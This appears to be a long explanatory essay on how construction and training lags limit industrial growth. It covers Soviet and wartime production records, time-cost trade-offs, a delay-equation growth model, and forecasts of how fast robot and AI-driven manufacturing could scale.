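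Skilled staff remained scarce. In early 1942 the Soviet aircraft industry had 215,000 unfilled jobs. A third of that year's recruits to the defence industries were jobless civilians whom the state had conscripted for work, and they still had to learn the job. A decree of December 1941 made it a crime to leave a defence plant without permission, and about 200,000 people a year went before military tribunals under it. Harrison concludes that such compulsion probably had limited economic effects. Output per worker in arms factories rose sharply in all the main warring countries, including those that relied much less on punishment.

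The Soviet state also could not command foreign suppliers. Magnitogorsk depended on American and German engineering firms and the Dnieper dam on American turbines, and shortages of gold limited what the state could buy abroad. Imported equipment did not guarantee speed either. Soviet engineers calculated that Magnitogorsk's excavators did only 30–40% as much work as similar machines in the United States.

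### How far can the official dates be trusted?

Completion dates in these countries often served a political purpose. In March 1932 Stalin congratulated the workers at Magnitogorsk on the "full operation" of their first blast furnace (*Magnitogorsk Iron and Steel Works Project, Magnitogorsk*). The furnace was producing iron, but most of the plant did not yet exist. The Soviet government also moved the end of its first Five-Year Plan from October 1933 to October 1932, and then to December 1932. Time's *Russia End Five Year Plan* reported that the country was then making 17,000 tons of iron a day instead of the planned 25,000.

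People on site had good reason to hide delays. Communist Party members at Magnitogorsk risked expulsion for saying a deadline was impossible, and some foremen recorded tens of thousands of cubic metres of digging that nobody had done.

Wartime reports are no more reliable. Evening Post's *Soviet Industry* (October 1941) repeated a claim that a Leningrad factory was back in full production three weeks after leaving the city, and that a thousand others had moved just as successfully. VVS Air War's *The Evacuation of the Soviet Aviation Industry in 1941* (2016) says that workers often completed their first aircraft two weeks after arriving, but gives no source. This may be true of aircraft assembled from parts that came on the same trains, but it can't describe normal production, given how far national output fell that winter.

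Archival research has corrected some of the record. Soviet histories described Norilsk as the result of rapid construction and left out the long delays that Ertz found. Stockholm School of Economics' *The southern Urals as a touchstone for Soviet wartime performance* uses regional archives to show that 329 enterprises, or parts of them, moved to the southern Urals, many more than historians had assumed. The paper also says the historian Marina Potiomkina has called for stricter methods of weighing the evacuation's successes against its failures.

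Archival reports are also biased. Norilsk's first director stressed the weather and late supplies to explain his failures, while his successor blamed him. Officials in Moscow were too far away to check. For all these projects, several months of output figures are better evidence than an opening date.

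## How far can a project be hurried, and how do separate lags limit growth?

Spending more can speed up most projects, but each further month saved usually costs more than the one before. A long lag delays an economy's first new output by the full length of the lag, but it slows later growth much less because the economy can build many things at once.

### Why does each month saved cost more?

Extra shifts are the simplest example of diminishing returns from hurrying a project. If a job takes twelve months on one shift, a second shift cuts it to six months and a third to four. The third shift costs at least as much as the second but saves only two months instead of six, and a fourth can't be added because three shifts already fill the day.

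Overlapping steps becomes riskier the further a manager takes it. Builders who start a few weeks before the design is finished seldom have to redo much, because most drawings are close to final by then. If they start a year early, they have to work from guesses and are more likely to have to redo what they build.

Trying several methods at once, as the Manhattan Project did with uranium, also saves less time with each added method. Scherer's *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (1966) showed that, under a variety of assumptions, parallel attempts shorten the expected time but raise the expected cost at an increasing rate. In an invented example, each attempt takes six months, costs $1 million and has a one-in-five chance of success.

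| Attempts at once | Expected time (months) | Expected cost ($ million) | Cost of each extra month saved ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5.0 | – |
| 2 | 16.7 | 5.6 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 6.2 | 16.5 | 6.6 |

The cost rises because a manager who makes sixteen attempts at once pays for all of them, instead of stopping at the first success. The first few parallel attempts save a lot of time relative to their cost, but the project still takes at least six months however many are made. Real projects probably gain less than this, because managers try the most promising methods first and the sixteenth is seldom as good as the first.

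### What have studies measured?

Economists measure the trade-off between speed and cost as an elasticity, the percentage by which cost rises when a project's duration falls by 1%. At an elasticity of 1.5, for example, finishing a $20 million plant 10% sooner would cost about $3 million more.

Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) studied the trade-off between time and cost for 29 product innovations. David Teece's *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* (1977) studied it for 20 projects to set up factories abroad with American technology. Teece found that shorter schedules cost more. The same percentage cut in time raised costs by a larger percentage for technology that nobody had yet used commercially, for large projects and for projects run by larger firms. Both samples are small, and the results depend on estimates of what a faster project would have cost, because nobody builds the same factory twice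 at different speeds.

A much larger study, *Time compression (dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018), found nearly the opposite in 459 oil and gas projects from 1997 to 2010. Building faster would have lowered the cost of about 88% of them and raised the cost of the other 12%. On average, finishing a month sooner would have saved $6.3 million.

Both findings can be right, because delay also costs money. Every month, the owner of a half-built plant pays for interest, site staff and crane hire. A badly run project can save on all of these by cutting waste and finishing sooner, but a well-run one has little waste left to cut and has to pay for night shifts to go faster. DuPont's test of the critical-path method fits this pattern, since saving the first two months added no cost, but saving the next two did.

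Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida may overstate the savings. A poor contractor or a hostile local government can make a project both slow and expensive, and a tighter schedule would not fix either problem. Still, better management could probably shorten many ordinary projects somewhat before going any faster would cost more.

Some things are hard to build up quickly at any price. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, called this "time compression diseconomies". Their comic example is an English lord's lawn, which needs only good soil, good seed, and five centuries of watering and mowing. They also suggest that students may learn less in a one-year business degree than in a two-year one, even if the school doubles every input except time.

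Dierickx and Cool explain this by distinguishing flows from stocks. Research spending is a flow, which a company can double tomorrow, but know-how is a stock that builds up over years. Spending twice as much for half as long usually adds less know-how than spending at the original rate for the full period. Their paper is theoretical and cites earlier studies for the claim about research. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Diseconomies of Time Compression* (2018), they and Luis Almeida Costa used a simulation to illustrate some causes of this shortfall, including limits on how much a firm can absorb at once.

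### Do more people help a late project?

The best-known warning about hurrying comes from Fred Brooks, who managed a large software project at IBM (he is not the economist who measured factory lead times). In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he wrote that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He called this an "outrageous oversimplification", according to Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*, but he had good reasons for it. Newcomers take time to become useful, and experienced staff have to stop work to teach them.

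In an invented example, ten people have four months of work left, or 40 person-months. The manager adds five more people, who each need three months of training that takes up half of one colleague's time. In those three months the original ten complete 22.5 person-months of work instead of 30. The full team of fifteen then needs about five more weeks, so the project finishes slightly later than it would have without the newcomers. If training had taken only two months, the project would have finished about ten days ahead of the original schedule.

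Larger teams also have more to coordinate. *Fred Brooks*, a collection of his remarks, includes his rule that if each part of a task must be coordinated separately with every other part, the coordination effort rises as n(n−1)/2, where n is the number of parts. With one worker on each part, going from ten workers to fifteen raises the number of pairs from 45 to 105.

The rule depends heavily on timing. If the same ten people had 24 months of work left, the five newcomers would help them finish more than six months sooner, not counting the extra coordination. Wartime programmes that hired beginners at the start could therefore benefit, even though their experienced workers produced less at first.

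### How does a lag limit sustained growth?

When an industry makes its own means of production, each round of new capital helps build the next. Suppose that each working unit of capital, such as a factory that makes factory equipment, produces enough in a year to build r new units. Each of these starts work L years later. The units that open today were therefore begun by the smaller stock of L years ago. If K(t) is the number of units working at time t, the number added per year is

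dK/dt = r·K(t − L)

If the stock grows at a steady rate g, it is proportional to exp(gt), where exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The stock of L years ago was then exp(−gL) times today's, which gives

g = r·exp(−gL)

The unknown g appears on both sides. Multiplying both sides by L·exp(gL) gives gL·exp(gL) = rL. The Lambert W function solves equations of this kind. W(z) is the number w for which w·exp(w) = z. So gL = W(rL), and

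g = W(rL)/L

*Transient Reviving Dynamics with an Exact Solution for Delay Differential Equations* (Ohira and Ohira, 2023) gives the same solution in general form. The equation has infinitely many other solutions, but *Some Special Cases in the Stability Analysis of Multi-Dimensional Time-Delay Systems* (2014) cites a proof that the main one, used here, always has the highest growth rate, so it dominates in the long run.

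The doubling time is 0.693 divided by g. With r = 1, each unit makes enough for one new unit a year:

| Lag L (years) | Growth rate g (per year) | Doubling time (years) | Units under construction per working unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 4.0 | 4.7 |

Increasing the lag from one year to five makes the first new factory take five times as long to arrive, but it only about doubles the doubling time, because builders start new factories before earlier ones open. With a five-year lag, nearly three factories are under construction for every one in operation, as the last column shows.

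Lags matter most when growth would otherwise be fast. A two-year lag cuts the growth rate by more than half when r = 1, but only from 10% to 8.4% a year when r = 0.1. The same lag would barely slow an economy growing by a few percent a year.

### What happens before growth settles down?

The formula describes steady growth, which takes time to establish. Suppose a country switches all 100 of its factories from making consumer goods to making equipment for new factories. With r = 1 and a five-year lag, no new factories open for five years. For the next five years, 100 open each year, all built with equipment from the original 100. The number of factories reaches 200 in year 6, 400 in year 8, 800 early in year 12 and 1,600 in the middle of year 14.

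The first doubling therefore takes 6 years, and the next three take 2.0, 3.2 and 2.3. Doubling times settle towards the formula's 2.6 years, so a forecaster who looked only at the second doubling, in years 6 to 8, would overestimate later growth. Bambi (2008), in *Endogenous Growth and Time-To-Build*, proved that a similar economy with a fixed building lag has a single steady growth path and approaches it through oscillations.

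Some projects finish sooner than others. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) models investment that takes effect gradually, some of it almost at once and some much later. If the average delay is one year and r = 1, growth is about 62% of its rate without a delay, compared with 57% when every project takes exactly a year. Growth is faster when delays vary because capital that arrives early can start producing more capital. The gap widens with longer delays. At an average of five years, the doubling time is 1.9 years when delays vary and 2.6 years when every project takes the same time.

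The formula also assumes that capital never wears out and that the country reinvests everything counted in r. If 5% of capital wears out each year, the doubling time with a five-year lag rises from 2.6 years to 2.8. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025) models an economy that invests only the output households don't consume, so higher consumption means a lower r.

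### When is a shorter lag worth the price?

Paying more for speed shortens the lag L but lowers r, because each unit of capital takes more of the economy's output to build. If builders can halve L by spending 50% more on each new unit, r falls from 1 to 0.67.

| Normal lag (years) | Doubling time at normal speed (years) | Doubling time when hurried (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 1.60 |
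| 5 | 2.61 | 2.25 |

The same premium for speed makes growth faster when the normal lag is five years, makes almost no difference when it is two years, and slows growth when it is one year. In every case, the first new unit arrives sooner. A government that needs weapons within two years may therefore be right to pay a premium that would be wasteful in a long expansion.

### Where does the formula fail?

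The formula assumes that everything an expansion needs can grow in parallel. Skilled teachers are a common exception. If each toolmaker takes four years to train one apprentice, the number of toolmakers doubles only every four years. If each factory needs a fixed number of toolmakers, the number of factories cannot grow faster than that for long, even if each takes only a year to build. Dierickx and Cool call such stocks interconnected, because the growth of one depends on the level of another. Some inputs, such as land or good dam sites, can hardly be expanded.

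The lag can also lengthen as orders pile up. Kalouptsidi's *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping* (2014) studied this in shipbuilding, where lags grow when investment is high. A new ship takes 18 months or more to arrive, depending on the market and free yard space, according to *Disentangling demand and supply shocks in the shipping freight market*. In April 2025 the average wait for a new bulk carrier, which carries cargo such as grain or ore, passed two and a half years, the longest in seven years. IFCHOR GALBRAITHS's *Average lead time for new bulk carrier orders have risen* (2025) attributes this mainly to limited yard capacity and to a surge in orders for container ships, which earn the yards more.

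With r = 1, lengthening the lag from 18 to 30 months raises the doubling time from 1.4 to 1.8 years. Growth would slow more if the queue kept growing, because the buyers' industry would then expand only as fast as its suppliers.

The formula also overestimates growth when one sector has to expand before another can start. In an invented example, steelworks supply the steel for new machine works, and machine works supply the equipment for new steelworks. Each plant makes enough in a year for one new plant of the other kind. If both kinds take two years to build, the pair still doubles every 1.6 years, as a single sector would. *A Delayed Generalized Lotka--Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition* (2026) gives the general rule for linked sectors with the same lag, which replaces r with numbers calculated from the strength of the links.

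If steelworks take six years to build and machine works still take two, long-run growth depends on the average lag of four years, and doubling takes 2.3 years. Saving a year in either sector has the same effect on long-run growth.

This still assumes that the existing steelworks have steel to spare. If other customers need all the steel, the country must spend six years building a steelworks before it can start on a machine works. The first new machine works then opens after eight years instead of two.

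## Would the same lags slow an industrial expansion driven by AI?

The same lags would probably slow an AI-driven expansion for the first few years. People would build and staff the factories that make the first robots, so past production ramps are a reasonable guide to how soon those robots could arrive. History is a poorer guide to what happens once robots build most of the new factories, because some lags, especially the time it takes to train workers, could then almost disappear.

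### How fast did output grow after past shocks?

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They compared how fast the output of six products grew before and after a sudden rise in demand. A multiplier of 2 means that output doubles in a year, and the last column divides the second multiplier by the first.

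| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

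The report concludes that such shocks speed up growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times "in the most comparable cases". Only four of the six rows fall in that range. Rubber accelerated far more and drones less. Rubber may be a special case because the industry started from almost nothing, but leaving it out makes the historical record look more uniform than it is.

Denain and Rivière then multiply today's robot growth by the same range, 1.4 to 2.2. Output of four-legged robots was doubling every 10 months, or growing 2.3-fold a year. The multiplication gives 3.2- to 5.1-fold growth a year, or a doubling every five to seven months (the report gives five to eight). The fastest of these rates is higher than any in the table, including rubber's. A product that is already growing quickly may not speed up by the same ratio as a slow-growing one. For drones, robotic arms and wheeled robots such as vacuum cleaners,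 the report estimates a doubling every 10 to 16 months.

Humanoid robots are harder to forecast. Factories made about 16,000 in 2025, and output was doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. The report therefore assumes that growth slows before a demand shock arrives at the end of 2027, when output would be about 200,000 a year. Applying the historical range gives 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030, which would require output to multiply by 3.7 to 5.3 each year for three years. American synthetic rubber output multiplied by about 4.5 each year from 1941 to 1944.

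Todd draws a bolder forecast from the same war in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, starting from the carmakers that switched to planes and tanks. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing roughly 135 billion kg. If car factories were half as efficient, by weight, at making 80 kg robots, they could produce more than 800 million a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks reaching that rate might take less than five years. If the factories can't convert, he calculates that growing from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if output doubled annually.

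In an online discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up?*, one commenter cited wartime aircraft production to suggest that people alone could make the same 100,000-fold jump in five years. That would require tenfold growth every year. American aircraft output by weight rose 45-fold in four years, or about 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, the jump would take about twelve years.

### What would hold up the first robot factories?

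Denain and Rivière also estimate that, if money were not a constraint, a new robot factory would take 6 to 9 months to build in China, where 10 to 12 months is usual, and two years or more in most Western countries. They think converting an American car plant to make robots could take 6 to 10 months.

The Chinese figure is based partly on Tesla's Shanghai factory, which took eight months to go from ground-breaking to trial production. It therefore leaves out the time before ground-breaking and the time needed to reach full output.

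Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière base this estimate on a 70,000-square-foot factory where the robot maker Agility aims to make 10,000 robots a year, and they assume it reaches 60% of that target. The factory currently makes 150 to 500 a year, so its output would have to rise at least twelvefold to reach that level.

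A shortage of workers seems less likely to delay assembly. The report estimates that the 20 plants would need about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Most could train during construction, as Wright Aeronautical's machine operators did in 1941.

The tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. A basic humanoid uses six of one type, planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year. Even if robot makers got them all, they could build only 500,000 humanoids a year. Robots with more dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers. Most other parts, such as cameras, batteries and bearings, are plentiful.

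Without a shock, Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and reach four times today's level by 2030. With one, they think it could reach 10 to 30 times today's level. If output had doubled by the time the shock came, it would have to grow another 5 to 15 times in about three years. American machine tool output rose eightfold in three years during the Second World War, so the lower end of that range has a precedent. But reducer makers need precision machine tools to expand, and they would be competing for them with everyone else building factories.

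Combining these limits gives the report's estimates of yearly output at the end of 2030, three years after the shock:

| Robot | Output in 2025 | Clearly achievable in 2030 | Plausible in 2030 | High end for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | more than 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

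The humanoid figures are lower than the 10 to 30 million from the historical comparison because building factories would take up much of 2028. Drone production increases faster because small workshops can make drones, as Ukraine has shown.

All these estimates assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots building robots. They therefore describe how an expansion might begin, and could be too low if AI is good enough to plan factories and solve production problems when it begins.

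### How fast could robots build robots?

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) divides the expansion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. It might watch a factory through workers' phone cameras, advise each person and reorganise the whole process. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better individual work could double output, better management could triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs could double it again. Together these would raise output about tenfold, which the paper's summary suggests could happen within a few years.

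That estimate is mainly about labour. Ten times as much physical output would also need far more steel, electricity and machinery, even if AI greatly reduced waste. Some of these gains would therefore not come until new mines, power stations and factories were built.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. To estimate how fast the number of robots could double, Davidson and Hadshar compare the value American manufacturing adds each year with the value of the equipment and buildings it uses. In 2022 it added about $2.6 trillion using about $5.4 trillion of capital (the paper prints "bn", evidently by mistake). At that rate, manufacturing could reproduce its own capital in about two years. They think abundant AI management could make this two to four times faster, so they estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

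Davidson and Hadshar's second method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that works day and night and replaces six people, each paid $40,000 a year, would take five months. Including the cost of quickly building new factories raises this to one or two years, and savings on human managers and engineers bring it back to about a year. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less. They also hedge, giving an initial doubling time of about a year in one part of the paper and "a few years" in another.

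They treat construction time as a small factor, but the growth formula for lags suggests that it matters. If $5.4 trillion of capital produces $2.6 trillion of new capital a year, continuous reinvestment with no lag would double the capital in about 1.4 years. A one-year lag raises the doubling time to 2.0 years, and a two-year lag raises it to 2.5.

Davidson and Hadshar expect that every one to five doublings in the number of robots will make them so much cheaper to build that their growth rate doubles. The third stage would use machines built at a very small scale that might copy themselves in days or weeks. That estimate comes from comparisons with living things such as fruit flies, and past factory lead times provide almost no evidence about it.

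### What do input-output tables add?

A single figure for manufacturing doesn't show how industries depend on one another. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Companion tables record each industry's equipment and buildings.

An invented economy with two industries shows how the method works. Making $100 of machinery a year takes $80 of machines and $20 of electricity. Each dollar of yearly electricity output takes $3 of machines, so the power supply needs another $60 of machines. Together, these $140 of machines make $100 of new ones a year. If all the new machines go into expansion and nothing wears out, the economy grows at a continuous rate of 100/140, or 71% a year, and doubles in just under a year.

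With hundreds of industries, the calculation looks for the mix that can grow together at the fastest steady rate. In matrix form,

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of each industry. Ax is what the industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and gBx is the new equipment and buildings needed to grow at rate g. Nothing is left for consumers. Robots and computer chips replace workers and count as two more kinds of capital.

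Binder finds that output could double roughly every year with full automation and the production methods of 2017. Construction lags lengthen the doubling time to "well under two years". An economy that reinvested only half its output would double about every 20 months. His more detailed calculations assume an average wait of six months for buildings, which corresponds to about a year of construction because materials are added gradually.

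Today's economy could not start growing that fast, because it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. Binder models the shift toward machinery with a simplified table of 71 industries. In the model, machinery output grows quickly, but electricity output takes about four years to double, then another two to double again. Electricity is slow because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital.

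Lags matter much more during this change than afterwards. In the model, with factories running nearly all the time, electricity output doubles in 2.4 years if new capital starts producing immediately. An average lag of roughly four to six months raises the doubling time to about four years, and a one-year lag raises it to more than five and a half years, even if every spare dollar is reinvested.

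The calculations include the time a factory takes to make a turbine or transformer, but leave out most of the time a buyer waits for the factory to start. This is reasonable for steady growth, since a queue means there are too few turbine factories, and the model allows more to be built. But a table of 71 industries can't show a shortage in one small branch, such as the foundries that grow single-crystal turbine blades. Large gas turbines take about five years to arrive, so doubling electricity output in four years looks optimistic unless solar panels and batteries supply much of the increase.

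The model's reliance on 2017 production methods may also make its growth estimates too low. Today's factories spend a lot on machinery to save expensive human labour. If robots made labour cheap, older methods that used more workers and less machinery could allow faster growth. With several such changes, the more detailed calculations give doubling times of four to eight months, though many of the inputs are rough guesses.

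A July 2026 interview with him, Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, describes annual doubling as possible even with heavy regulation, but his fastest estimates assume that AI eliminates the time spent on permits. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, replied in September that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little idea of how likely it is. That is fair, because the tables assume full automation and show what production could support, not what owners and governments would choose.

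### Which lags would AI shorten?

AI could shorten the training lag more than any other. Toolmakers need years to train each apprentice, but once an AI system has learned the job, its owner can copy it to every suitable robot almost at once. Binder's estimates depend on this, because it means that training workers no longer delays growth.

However, the first system still has to learn, and an AI engineer in a chip factory would wait the same three months as a human to see the result of a change. Many copies could test different changes at once, which would reduce the number of rounds but not the length of each. Davidson and Hadshar also note that data on physical tasks is expensive to gather.

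Some jobs may take longer to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people whose tasks were automated could move to the remaining ones. But retraining office workers as toolmakers, for example, takes time, so growth would still have to wait if the remaining tasks were skilled ones.

AI could also shorten planning and design. In Mayer's survey of American factories, planning took 7 of the 22 months, so even instant planning would have saved only about a third. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* applies the argument to Willow Run, which took about three years to reach a bomber an hour. The *AI 2027* scenario supposes that superintelligent AI could manage a similar change in one year, though the essay's author is sceptical. AI could probably have redrawn the B-24 in days, but Ford would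 still have had to make more than 30,000 dies and get the plant working.

Robots can work 168 hours a week, about four times as many as a person working one shift. This would shorten any step that depends on labour, but it wouldn't make concrete harden faster. Taiwanese chip factories and American wartime sites already used extra shifts, so a forecaster who divides their times by four counts some of the same gain twice.

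Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the whole industrial expansion two to ten times faster than in the past. No single speedup can be right for every lag, because AI might cut design from months to days but barely change how long a steel casting takes to cool.

As the growth formula shows, an economy can offset long construction times by starting more projects at once, but someone has to pay for the unfinished factories. Toolmakers in 1940 were reluctant to expand because they feared that demand would collapse, and turbine makers are reluctant today for the same reason. Government orders helped in the 1940s, and the owners of a very profitable AI system might make similar commitments.

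A new expansion may also be harder than past ones. The United States began rearming in 1940 with millions of unemployed people and a large car industry, which stopped making cars for civilians early in 1942. An AI boom might start with most factories already busy. The lack of spare capacity would matter less for robot assembly, which needs few workers, than for construction, power and mining. Converting car plants would mainly save time on buildings, and robot makers would still be short of gear reducers.

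Supply chains are also deeper than they were in 1940. *The economy is a graph, not a pipeline*, written by a manufacturing engineer in January 2026, argued that automated mines, metalworks and machine factories could grow largely on their own, buying only a few things from outside, such as chips. A commenter replied that almost every industry depends on steel, concrete, copper wire and many other common goods, so a self-sufficient group of industries would have to resemble the economy of a large country.

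The reply is strong against a small group of factories in a desert, but weaker against an expansion across the United States or China, which already have most of these industries. Chips are the hardest case. Binder finds that the robots and chips needed for automation are a small fraction of total output, but production can stop if even a minor input is unavailable. A new chip factory takes three to five years to build and reach full output.

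Governments could remove some waiting for permits. Binder argues that strict rules in one place would push factories to another, and that competition would make a worldwide ban hard to sustain. This is more convincing for factories than for mines, because copper deposits can't be moved. Some permits also require testing that would still be necessary if governments waived the permits. A new reactor, for example, needs about a year of trials after its builders have finished most of the work.

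The time it takes to open a mine could be the most problematic lag for these forecasts. Binder's calculations allow for poorer ore by making mines more expensive, which barely slows growth because mining is only about 1% of output. But the typical new mine opens well over a decade after discovery. Robots could shorten exploration and construction by drilling many sites at once and working underground around the clock. In the meantime, an expansion would have to rely on existing mines, substitutes such as aluminium wiring, and the 30 or so large copper deposits already close to production.
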